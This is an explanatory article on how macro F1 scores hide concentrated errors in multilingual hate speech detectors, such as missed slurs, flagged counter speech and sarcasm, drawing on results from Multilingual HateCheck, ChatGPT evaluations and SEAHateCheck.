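# How macro F1 hides systematic errors in multilingual hate speech detection: slurs, sarcasm and honorifics

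## What macro F1 measures and what it leaves out

Hate speech detection automatically sorts text into hateful and non-hateful. Online platforms use detectors to pick out posts for removal or review by a moderator, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hatred circulates and whom it targets. Definitions differ between laws, platforms and datasets. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an English test suite, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to it. Protected groups share a characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation, so an insult to a profession falls outside this definition. Many datasets instead use the wider label "offensive", which also covers plain swearing.

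Researchers usually rank detectors by macro F1, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from counts of right and wrong decisions. These counts don't show which posts a detector got wrong, so a detector can reach a high macro F1 while missing nearly every post that contains one community's slur, or nearly every sarcastic attack, if such posts make up a small part of the test.

### Training and testing a detector

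To build a detector, people first label posts as hateful or not. Researchers then train a model on most of the labelled posts and keep the rest back. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) took this usual approach in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*. They started from XLM-T, a language model already trained on general text and on 198 million Twitter posts in more than 30 languages, and trained it further on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The result is a fine-tuned encoder, a smaller language model trained on labelled posts to classify text. In Spanish and Portuguese, they used 80% of the tweets for training, 10% for development (comparing settings) and 10% as a held-out test set, which comes from the same collection as the training data but is kept back for scoring. The Spanish collection had 4,950 tweets, so its test set had about 495.

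The team also ran the model on languages such as Hindi and Polish, for which it had received no labelled examples. This is called zero-shot use, and the term also covers instructing a large language model to judge posts without giving it labelled examples.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled posts. Because hateful posts are usually the minority, a model can reduce its errors by rarely flagging anything. A common remedy is to give errors on the rare class more weight. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (Oguntade, 2026) did this for detectors of polarization (hostility towards opposing groups) in English and Swahili. Each class's weight was the total number of posts divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of posts in that class. With 1,000 hateful posts among 10,000, a hateful post would get a weight of 5 and a harmless one about 0.56. When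 Oguntade removed the weights from the English detector, a fine-tuned mDeBERTa-v3, macro F1 on validation posts fell from 0.803 to 0.721 as the model shifted towards predicting the majority class.

Class weights give a post containing a rare slur no more weight than any other hateful post. From each training run, Oguntade also saved the version with the highest macro F1 on the validation posts. The score therefore affects which version of a detector is kept, well before anyone ranks it against other detectors.

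### From four counts to one score

Researchers score a detector by comparing its decision on each test post with the human label. A confusion matrix is a table showing how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs.

| | Detector flags the post | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Post is hateful | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Post is not hateful | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

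Three rates follow from these counts.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only a single blatant post may have perfect precision but almost no recall.

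F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers: precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. Substituting the counts and simplifying leaves

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This formula omits true negatives, so the many harmless posts that a detector correctly leaves alone do not raise its F1 on the hateful class. But swapping precision and recall leaves the score unchanged. A detector with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with precision of 0.6 and recall of 0.9. The first misses four in ten hateful posts, while four in ten of the posts flagged by the second are harmless.

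The calculation so far concerns the hateful class. For the non-hateful class, true negatives take the place of true positives, and the two kinds of error swap roles. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes, which for two classes is

Macro F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

"Unweighted" means that each class contributes half of the result, whether it holds 50% of the posts or 5%.

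A second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the two formulas agree only when precision equals recall in every class, and that otherwise the second gives a higher score, by as much as 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 of 10,200 items right, and all 10,000 errors go in the same direction. The mean of the F1 scores is 0.02, while the second formula gives 0.505. They recommend the mean of F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, quotes a team that trained its system for a 2023 competition without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 the other way.

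### Why the field prefers it to accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is simpler than macro F1 but fails when one class is rare. *Overview of OSACT4 Arabic Offensive Language Detection Shared Task* (Mubarak, Darwish and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition whose test set held 2,000 Arabic tweets, 101 of them hateful under a definition that included attacks on political and sporting affiliation. A detector that flags nothing gets 1,899 tweets right, an accuracy of 95.0%. Its F1 is 0 on the hateful class and 0.974 on the other, so its macro F1 is 0.487. One team's second run had exactly these scores. Another team fine-tuned AraBERT, an Arabic language model, and reached 96.7% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.823. That is an improvement over flagging nothing of under two points in accuracy and about 34 points in macro F1.

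Accuracy and macro F1 sometimes rank systems differently. OffensEval, a 2019 competition on offensive English tweets, included a task of deciding whether an offensive tweet had a target, and most did. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020), answering "targeted" every time had an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro F1 of 0.47, while the Duluth team's best system had 0.88 and 0.60. The organisers made macro F1 the official measure because the classes were strongly imbalanced (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, 2019). On their main task, separating offensive from inoffensive tweets, answering "not offensive" every time had a macro F1 of 0.42, and the winning BERT model had 0.829.

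An overall F1 can hide poor results on a small class when large classes dominate the score. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained to sort 24,802 English tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. Its overall F1 was 0.90. Hate speech made up 5% of the tweets, and on that class the classifier had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. Macro F1 would have given that class a third of the weight.

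*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) repeats the argument from class imbalance almost unchanged, and macro F1 was still the scoring measure in *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a multilingual competition on polarization that drew more than 1,000 participants. Researchers often use macro F1 out of habit, though. Opitz read 42 overview papers from recent language processing competitions and found that macro F1 was the most common measure. Nearly three quarters of the papers gave no reason for their choice of measure, or only a stock phrase about standard practice, and fewer than a quarter printed a formula.

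The Arabic competition shows why the formula matters. The top-ranked hate speech entry has a published macro F1 of 95.2 and an accuracy of 95.9%, which means about 82 errors. With that many errors and only 101 hateful tweets, F1 on the hateful class cannot exceed 0.71, and macro F1 cannot reach 0.85. The published number must come from another calculation, most likely weighted F1, which multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the posts and so lets the majority class dominate again. The entry's published recall is also 95.9, which fits this explanation because weighted recall always equals accuracy.

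### How a failed slur disappears

Macro F1 reveals when a detector neglects the hateful class as a whole, which is what its adopters wanted. It can still hide when a detector neglects a smaller group of examples within a class.

Macro F1 can hide poor performance even on an entire class. *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a team's report on its polarization detector, gives an accuracy of 0.931 and a macro F1 of 0.817 for Hausa. F1 on the polarized posts, which the detector is meant to find, was only 0.672, implying about 0.96 on the rest. Reporting F1 for each class alongside the average makes this gap visible. It does not show failures within a class, because every formula above is computed from the four counts, which are the same whichever posts in the class the errors fall on.

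In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 posts, 1,000 are hateful, and 50 of those use one community's slur. Detector A catches 850 of the other 950 hateful posts, misses all 50 with the slur, and wrongly flags 150 non-hateful posts. That gives 850 true positives, 150 false negatives, 150 false positives and 8,850 true negatives. F1 is 1,700 / 2,000 = 0.85 on the hateful class and 17,700 / 18,000 = 0.983 on the non-hateful class, so macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.917.

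Detector B is the same as A except that it catches 45 of the 50 slur posts, about the same rate as for other hateful posts. This raises its TP to 895, lowers its FN to 105, and gives it a macro F1 of 0.931. Detector C also catches 45 of the 50, but it misses 45 more of the other hateful posts than A does, and these are spread across many words and topics.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
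|---|---|---|---|
| Slur posts caught, of 50 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Other hateful posts caught, of 950 | 850 | 850 | 805 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 9,000 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| F1, hateful class | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| F1, non-hateful class | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Macro F1 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

Because A misses every use of the slur, it scores 1.4 points lower than B. Few readers of a ranking would suspect such a failure from a gap that small, since slightly worse performance everywhere could as easily produce it. A and C have the same confusion matrix, so they tie on accuracy, precision, recall and both versions of macro F1. Yet C catches nine in ten uses of the slur, while A gives the community it targets no protection from it.

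Missing a rare slur lowers macro F1 less than missing a common one. If only 10 of the 1,000 hateful posts contained the slur and A's totals stayed the same, catching nine of the ten would raise macro F1 by less than 0.3 points. Errors on slurs against small communities therefore affect the score least, because few posts in a general collection contain those slurs.

False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of posts. Suppose that 200 of the 9,000 harmless posts come from members of the community who use the word among themselves, and that all 150 false alarms are on those posts. The false positive rate is then 1.7% overall but 75% for those 200 posts, and macro F1 is still 0.917.

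Opitz shows that macro F1 also changes with the proportion of each class in the test set, even when the detector's error rate on each class stays the same. If detector A kept its recall of 0.85 and its false positive rate of 1.7% on 10,000 posts of which only 100 were hateful, it would flag 85 hateful posts and 165 harmless ones, and its macro F1 would drop to about 0.74. Scores from test sets with different shares of hate are therefore not directly comparable. Multilingual studies often also average the scores over languages. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this can mask the gaps for languages with little data.

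### Slurs, sarcasm and honorifics

Errors are especially likely to concentrate in three kinds of language: community vocabulary, sarcasm and honorifics. Community vocabulary means words whose force depends on who says them to whom, slurs above all. A detector trained without examples of a slur tends to miss it, and one trained only on abusive uses tends to flag every use. It then wrongly flags reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without contempt, and counter speech, which opposes hate speech, often by quoting it. Hateful sarcasm is a form of implicit hate, which is hate expressed without openly hateful words. Detectors tend to miss it because its words look neutral or even kind. Honorifics are words or grammatical forms that mark respect for the person addressed or mentioned. A speaker can express contempt in polite grammar, which a detector may miss, or drop the polite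 form among friends, which a detector may wrongly flag.

Pronouns show how strong such grammatical signals can be. For *SOLD* (2022), a dataset for detecting offensive language in Sinhala, researchers collected tweets by keyword. Three of the keywords translate as "you" or "to you", and 79%, 72% and 64% of the tweets containing them were offensive. A detector trained on such data can do well by treating the pronoun itself as offensive, but it would then also flag the inoffensive tweets, which make up 21% to 36% of the total for each pronoun.

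Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that misses and false alarms of this sort all arise because detectors judge vocabulary and surface form instead of what a message does. They tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models (models built to screen text for harm), in eleven languages, using hateful posts paired with harmless look-alikes. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than an individual native speaker did. They hypothesise that a system built around the function of messages would do better, but they do not test this.

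The same study warns that if researchers report only false positives, a language that the system handles badly can appear to be the most fairly treated, because a detector that flags almost nothing in a language raises few false alarms there. Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one text, makes detection harder because single-language training sets contain little of it.

### Slices, functional tests and minimal pairs

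A slice is a subset of test posts that share a feature, such as a word, a rhetorical device like sarcasm, or a target group. Disaggregated evaluation reports results for each slice instead of one overall score. It would make detector A's failure easy to see by showing "0 of 50" next to "850 of 950".

The error rate for a category of posts should be calculated over all the posts in that category. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports that implicit hate, such as sarcastic or veiled remarks, accounted for about 5% of the English errors of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a large language model that has since been replaced. Because this figure is a share of errors, we can't tell from it whether the model caught most of the implicitly hateful posts or hardly any without knowing how many were in the test.

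Measuring a classifier's errors on a particular slur also requires enough posts that contain it. In the Spanish tweets that Röttger and colleagues used for Multilingual HateCheck, 41.5% are labelled hateful, so a test set of 495 contains about 205 hateful tweets. A slur that occurred in one hateful tweet in twenty would appear there about ten times, too few to judge the classifier's performance on it without a confidence interval.

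Functional tests get round the shortage by using purpose-written posts. Each test is a set of cases that share one correct label and check one ability, such as recognising hate expressed with a slur. The original HateCheck has 29 tests, 18 hateful and 11 non-hateful, with 3,728 cases. Röttger and colleagues generated most cases from templates, filling the same sentence with the name of each protected group in turn, and kept a case only if at least four of five annotators confirmed its label. Requiring agreement limits what HateCheck can cover. It leaves out humour because the researchers' interviewees and the literature did not agree on when a joke is hateful, so a detector can pass every test without being tested on sarcasm.

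A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one feature, which isolates that feature's effect on the detector. The correct label changes in some pairs, such as HateCheck's "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants", and stays the same in others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models in September 2026 on 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the recall on each class) above 0.95 on the full suite. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Because the sentences were otherwise identical, differences in difficulty between the groups' test cases cannot explain the gap.

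Wang and Song also compared the models' explanations. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but its explanation of the same wording about at least one other group cited protected status. Such explanations do not reliably describe what happens inside a model, and Wang and Song treat them only as its stated criteria. They then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the instructions, with sex listed among the protected characteristics, but this did not close the gap for women.

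## Missed slurs in Spanish, Italian and Polish: Multilingual HateCheck

HateCheck covers only English. Its 2022 successor, Multilingual HateCheck, applies the same method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Röttger and colleagues used it to test XTC, an encoder they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. On held-out tweets, XTC scored best in Spanish, but it missed more than half of the suite's Spanish cases that expressed hate with a slur.

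### Building the suite

The suite has 36,582 cases, ranging from 3,378 in Mandarin to 3,815 in Polish. Each language has 27 functional tests except Mandarin, which has 25 because it has fewer tests for disguised spellings. In every language, nine of the tests cover non-hateful content, including swearing that attacks nobody, praise for protected groups, insults aimed at individuals or professions, and counter speech. The tests largely follow the English original, whose designers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff of non-governmental organisations in the UK, the US and Germany.

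For each language, one native speaker with experience of researching or annotating hate speech wrote the cases. They started from the English cases but adapted idioms, swear words and slurs instead of translating them literally. As in the English suite, most cases (88.6%) come from templates. Some templates have a slot for a slur instead of a group name, such as a Dutch one meaning "To me you are a [slur]". Languages with grammatical case and gender need more kinds of slot. For example, "the Jew" in German is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence but "den Juden" as its object. The cases in each language cover seven groups, which the team chose for local relevance. Women are included in all ten languages, while lower-caste people are included only in Hindi.

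Three native-speaking annotators then checked each case against written guidelines. At least two of the three contradicted the expert's label on 0.7% of the Italian cases, 2.0% of the Polish and 2.4% of the Spanish, but on 11.5% of the Mandarin and 21.2% of the French. Unlike the English suite, the multilingual one kept even these cases. The experts reviewed the disagreements and attributed most to annotators not applying the guidelines. Some annotators labelled clearly hateful slurs as harmless, and they often labelled abuse of people outside the protected groups as hateful. The labels in Spanish, Italian and Polish are therefore fairly reliable, but results in French need more caution.

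Multilingual HateCheck omits two of the English tests, those for reclaimed slurs and for slur homonyms (harmless words spelled the same as a slur), because most of the ten languages had no direct equivalents. As a result, the suite has a test for hateful uses of slurs but no matching test for harmless ones.

### What XTC missed and what it wrongly flagged

XTC was a good detector by the usual standard, macro F1. On held-out tweets, it scored 84.7 out of 100 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese, higher than the results in the papers that introduced the three datasets. Perspective, a free moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit (which also commissioned the Multilingual HateCheck suite), scored 70.7 in Italian and 64.1 in Portuguese on the same tweets in February 2022.

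XTC's accuracy on hate expressed with a slur was 43.3% in Spanish, 51.1% in Polish and 52.1% in Italian. These figures are also its recall, because every case in the test is hateful. Random guessing would score about 50%. XTC was trained on thousands of labelled tweets in Spanish and Italian, while Polish was a zero-shot language, with no labelled training data. The model was much better at detecting explicit dehumanisation (calling a group a plague, for example), catching 84.3% of cases in Spanish, 87.9% in Polish and 95.0% in Italian, so its problem with slurs was not a general failure to detect hate in these languages.

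In Portuguese, XTC caught 77.1% of the slur cases. Its three training languages therefore rank in the reverse order on slurs compared with held-out tweets. Three languages are too few to establish a rule, and the slurs differ between them. Still, anyone relying on the held-out scores would have trusted XTC most in the language where it missed slurs most often.

The topics of the training data may explain part of this. The Spanish tweets come from a 2019 competition on hatred of immigrants and women, and the Italian ones concern immigrants, Muslims and Roma. The Spanish part of the suite covers women and six other groups: black, gay, trans, Indigenous, Jewish and disabled people. If few slurs against those six groups occur in the training tweets, few will occur in the held-out tweets, so missing them would barely lower the held-out score.

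The Italian results for each target group fit this account. On cases from identical templates, XTC's macro F1 was 72.4 for immigrants, whom the training tweets covered, and 64.4 for disabled people. But the topics of the training tweets cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also varied in French, where XTC had no training tweets, from 56.4 for gay people to 70.9 for women.

Even within the suite, missed slurs barely lower macro F1. The published percentages suggest that about 150 of the roughly 3,750 Spanish cases are slur cases. If XTC had caught all of them and classified every other case the same way, its Spanish macro F1 would have risen from 69.5 to about 71.5.

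XTC also flagged many non-hateful cases as hateful. One test uses negated hateful statements, such as a Polish sentence meaning "Let us not stand idly by while disabled people are murdered". XTC's accuracy on these ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. Two other tests cover counter speech, in which someone objects to hate. In the first, the reply quotes the hateful statement, as in an Arabic case that translates as "What made you say that women disgust you?" XTC's accuracy on this test ranged from 10.3% in Arabic to 61.4% in Polish. In the second, the reply refers directly to the hate, as in a Hindi case meaning that it is not right to call people by a certain name. XTC got only 9.6% of the Arabic cases in this test right and flagged the rest as hateful.

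Röttger and colleagues conclude that XTC relies partly on crude rules, such as treating the name of a protected group as a sign of hate. XTC caught 76.9% of the Arabic slur cases without being trained on any labelled Arabic tweets, but it also flagged 52.4% of the Arabic statements that praised a protected group, against 26.2% in Polish. A detector that flags Arabic text this readily will catch many slurs it does not recognise, so the 76.9% may overstate how much it transferred from other languages.

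### Two languages with almost the same score

On the whole suite, XTC had a macro F1 of 69.5 in Spanish and 69.6 in Italian. Its F1 scores for each class were also close, at 79.9 in Spanish and 81.5 in Italian on hateful cases, and 59.1 and 57.8 on non-hateful cases. These similar scores hide differences between the two languages in XTC's accuracy on single tests, which is rounded down to whole percentages here.

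| Test | Correct label | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 43 | 52 |
| Hate phrased as a question | Hateful | 72 | 87 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | Non-hateful | 64 | 31 |
| Insult to an individual, not as a group member | Non-hateful | 92 | 60 |
| Praise for a protected group | Non-hateful | 71 | 81 |

XTC misses more hate in Spanish than in Italian, but in Spanish it doesn't flag most personal insults or most of this kind of counter speech. In Italian, it flags two in five personal insults and more than two thirds of the replies that object to hate. The Spanish detector therefore needs examples of slurs, while the Italian one needs examples of people arguing against hatred.

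The experts did not translate the cases literally, so a gap of a few points between two languages may come from the wording of the cases or the choice of slurs. Gaps of more than 30 points, such as those on counter speech and personal insults, are much harder to explain that way.

### ChatGPT on the same tests

Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran the suite on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gave the model the suite's definition of hate speech, including its list of protected characteristics, but no labelled examples, and asked for a yes or no on each statement. The next table compares gpt-3.5-turbo's results with XTC's, again with accuracies rounded down.

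| | XTC, Spanish | XTC, Italian | XTC, Polish | ChatGPT, Spanish | ChatGPT, Italian | ChatGPT, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, whole suite | 69.5 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 43 | 52 | 51 | 98 | 95 | 84 |
| Negated hate | 35 | 33 | 35 | 84 | 95 | 85 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 40 | 37 | 61 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | 64 | 31 | 44 | 46 | 31 | 34 |
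| Insult to an individual | 92 | 60 | 90 | 44 | 58 | 50 |

ChatGPT detected most slurs in every language, with a low of 82.2% in Hindi. Part of the shortfall came from cases it declined to label, which made up 5.3% of the Polish slur cases and 10.0% of the Hindi ones. It also handled negation far better than XTC, except in Hindi and Arabic, where it misclassified most negated statements.

ChatGPT's macro F1 is higher than XTC's in all ten languages, by between 9 and 19 points, but its accuracy on counter speech that quotes hate is lower in every language except Portuguese. In Arabic it got only 1.4% of these cases right. A platform that replaced XTC with ChatGPT because of its macro F1 would have protected people from slurs much better, but it would also have flagged more people who quote hateful remarks to object to them. Das and colleagues call such errors "unacceptable" because they penalise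 users for answering hatred.

The suite has no reclaimed slurs or homonyms, so a detector could get a perfect score on its slur test by flagging every sentence that contains a slur. An English experiment in the same study suggests that ChatGPT tended to do this. The experiment used HatemojiCheck, a functional test suite for hate written with emoji. ChatGPT caught all 430 cases built on the pattern "I hate [slur]", with emoji replacing some of the letters. When the sentence became "I hate people who say [slur]", it was right only 51.6% of the time. On the two slur tests that exist only in the English HateCheck, its accuracy was 75.3% for reclaimed slurs and 73.3% for homonyms, compared with 99.3% for hateful slurs.

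### Results from newer models

When a model works from instructions, its errors depend partly on how those instructions define hate speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL) various definitions and tested them on the English HateCheck, among other data. The effect of the definition on performance varied by model and dataset. More detailed definitions reduced misses in some cases and mainly false alarms in others. Newer models make few errors of either kind on the English suite. Wang and Song measured the balanced accuracy of four of them in September 2026, and the scores imply that each model judged at least 90% of the non-hateful cases correctly. Their remaining errors could still fall mainly on counter speech, because balanced accuracy, like macro F1, doesn't show how errors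 are distributed within a class.

More recently, a different kind of detector has also missed slurs. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. It averaged 70.3 across 17 English tasks, compared with 68.5 for the best published system on each task. They then tested it on every language of HateCheck. Its performance was "notably poor" on slurs but nearly perfect on non-hateful cases across languages. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern in 2023.

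The training data included 39,944 examples from an English corpus devoted to slurs, but this training did not carry over to other languages. Edman and colleagues attribute this to slurs being specific to each language, and the good results on non-hateful cases to the model's familiarity with harmless text. Alternatively, English training may have made the model less likely to flag anything in other languages, in which case it could pass the counter speech tests without recognizing counter speech. Their comparison of training amounts also suggests this. On the functional tests, the fully trained model did worse than the original Qwen model, while a version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally did better.

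Which weakness persists seems to depend on how the detector was built. ChatGPT, working from instructions alone, caught most slurs but also flagged much of the counter speech. Models fine-tuned on labelled posts tend to miss slurs that were absent from those posts, whether because the posts were in another language or because they concerned other targets. Nobody appears to have published per-test results in the ten languages for a 2026 frontier model. The nearest evidence is from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which found that GPT-5.1 reached high recall on real tweets only with very low precision. That is consistent with heavy flagging, though precision also falls when hateful posts are rare.

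### Are the cases too artificial?

All these results come from test cases that read like templates, unlike real posts. The cases average 8.5 words and have no thread, image or author. Experts wrote them to be clearly hateful or clearly not, and about 70% are hateful, a far higher share than on any general platform. A detector could plausibly do much better or much worse on real posts than on these cases.

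Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, fine-tuned XLM-T, the model underlying XTC, on the same collection of Spanish tweets and compared it with instructed models. On 2,000 held-out tweets, XLM-T had a macro F1 of 82.78, and the best instructed model without examples scored 64.79. On the Spanish part of Multilingual HateCheck, XLM-T scored only 67.93, while the best instructed model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86.37 when asked only whether each comment was hateful. With the same question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.14 on the real tweets, where flagging none of them would have scored about 37.

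So a high total on the suite is very weak evidence of how well a model will perform on a given stream of posts. The held-out score may not be accurate either, because the same people collected and labelled the training and held-out tweets in the same way. This gave the encoder an advantage that it would lose on another platform or with another set of targets.

Röttger and colleagues claim less for their suite than the objection assumes. They present it as a way to diagnose specific weaknesses, not to demonstrate general strengths, and they want researchers to use it alongside real posts. On this view, a pass proves little, because a detector that recognises a slur in an eight-word sentence may still miss it in a rambling, misspelt post. Missing the slur in the short sentence does reveal a gap worth investigating, since the slur is often the main evidence of hate there.

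However, XTC may catch more than 43.3% of real posts that contain slurs, because these often contain other signs of hostility. The template cases are also not independent. If XTC does not recognise a slur, it will probably miss most of the sentences that contain it, so the Spanish result may reflect a few slurs that it nearly always misses and others that it nearly always catches. The natural next step is to break the result down by slur, then look in real posts for the ones XTC misses most often.

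The high share of hateful cases affects the overall scores but not the accuracy on each test, because all cases in a test have the same correct label. With 69.7% of cases hateful, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 82 on the hateful class, higher than XTC's 79.9 in Spanish. The macro F1 of that detector would be 41, while a detector that flagged nothing would have a macro F1 of 23.

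Ghorbanpour and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-T separately on Hindi, Arabic and French tweets, 11.0% to 22.5% of which were hateful. Its macro F1 on the suite was 23.26 in Hindi, 25.47 in Arabic and 26.61 in French. Compared with the baselines, these scores show that the detectors flagged almost nothing. XTC, built on the same model, flagged far too much in Hindi and Arabic. The share of hate in the training tweets probably explains some of the difference, since XTC's three collections were 31.5% to 41.8% hateful.

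The strongest argument for functional tests is that they work on any detector that returns a decision, so outsiders can examine a commercial service without seeing its training data or code. The original HateCheck study tested two commercial models this way, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of moderation services, cites it as a prominent example of such work.

The method's main weakness is that it finds only the failures that somebody thought to test. The choice of tests drew on interviews in three Western countries, and one expert per language chose the wording and the slurs. Others have tried to widen the range. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) examines whether language models can write better test cases than templates, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages. A moderation team can also insert the slurs that matter on its own platform into Multilingual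 HateCheck's templates, but it would have to write the harmless uses of those words itself.

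## Local slang and mixed languages: tests for Southeast Asia and India

Test suites draw on local usage to different degrees. *SEAHateCheck*, published in March 2026, covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It keeps HateCheck's list of tests and translates its English templates, but local experts chose the target groups and slurs. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) had already done much the same for Singapore. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) went further for Hindi, adding six tests based on how people in India mix languages and scripts online. One of the detectors it tested caught none of the hate in Hindi typed in Roman letters.

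### From English templates to local cases

*SEAHateCheck* uses HateCheck's definition of hate speech. In each country, two experts in sociology and linguistics consulted national laws to decide which groups to protect. The lists for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV, and only Thailand's includes vulnerable workers. Local experts also named common slurs.

Language models then drafted translations of 655 English templates. For Indonesian, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 27 templates that people had already translated, used it to translate the full set, and had two native speakers edit the output line by line. For the other three languages, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o produced the drafts in three rounds. Translators and local experts first finalized the translation of one template for each of the 22 tests. The models used these translations as examples when drafting the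 next 100 templates, and used those 100 as examples for the rest. Two translators per language picked a draft, edited it or wrote their own.

Filling the templates with group names and slurs gave more than 30,000 cases. Three native speakers labelled each case in a subset of 16,415, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no problem with wording or missing context. In their comments on the translated sentences, Indonesian annotators described some as long and word-for-word, and speakers from Jakarta and Surabaya disagreed about whether an everyday word for "and" was too formal. Thai annotators found some of the slurs too mild to make a sentence hateful.

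To get more colloquial language, the team gave checked cases as examples to SEA-LION v2.1, a language model built for the region, and had it write 19,802 more cases in the four languages. Annotators reviewed only 100 of these per language. On average, 72% passed every check, but in Tagalog only 61% did. In Indonesian, annotators judged that only 47% of the cases tested what they were supposed to test.

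Neither set has tests for altered spellings in these four languages. The team also left code-mixing, such as Tagalog mixed with English, for future work, although they say people in the region often use it to evade moderation.

### Was Tagalog the hardest language, and slang the hardest test?

The team gave 12 models a definition of hate speech but no examples, and asked them to label each case. Nine were open models with three to nine billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. All 12 date from 2024 or January 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

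The abstract of *SEAHateCheck* reports that accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. On the checked cases, the average F1 of the 12 models was 66.7 in Tagalog, 71.3 in Thai, 74.2 in Indonesian and 77.6 in Vietnamese. (The study does not specify which F1 it used, but the values fit macro F1.) However, Tagalog was the weakest language for only eight models, while Thai was the weakest for the four best (o3-mini, Gemini, Gemma 2 and a Southeast Asian version of Gemma 2). The lowest Tagalog score, 53.8, came from Pangea, whose developers had left Tagalog out of its multilingual training. The low average therefore seems to reflect gaps in the weaker models' training at least as much as any difficulty with Tagalog itself.

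The abstract also reports that slang-based tests were the hardest. No test has that name, and the closest is the one for hate expressed with a slur. The next table shows the percentage of slur cases that each of the three commercial models caught, along with its F1 on all cases of the same kind.

| Cases | o3-mini: F1 | o3-mini: slurs | Gemini: F1 | Gemini: slurs | DeepSeek: F1 | DeepSeek: slurs |
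|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog, checked | 82.6 | 75 | 78.5 | 67 | 66.0 | 42 |
| Thai, checked | 80.2 | 82 | 76.5 | 78 | 67.0 | 15 |
| Vietnamese, checked | 87.6 | 33 | 79.8 | 67 | 77.3 | 33 |
| Tagalog, machine-written | 74.8 | 24 | 64.1 | 13 | 53.9 | 7 |
| Thai, machine-written | 77.2 | 55 | 71.8 | 43 | 58.5 | 12 |
| Indonesian, machine-written | 81.5 | 32 | 75.3 | 19 | 59.8 | 19 |

The claim about slang mostly holds on the machine-written cases. In Tagalog, o3-mini caught 24% of the slur cases but at least 79% of every other kind of hate. Counter speech was harder on the checked cases, where o3-mini caught 75% of the Tagalog slurs but correctly passed as non-hateful only 14% of the replies that quote hate.

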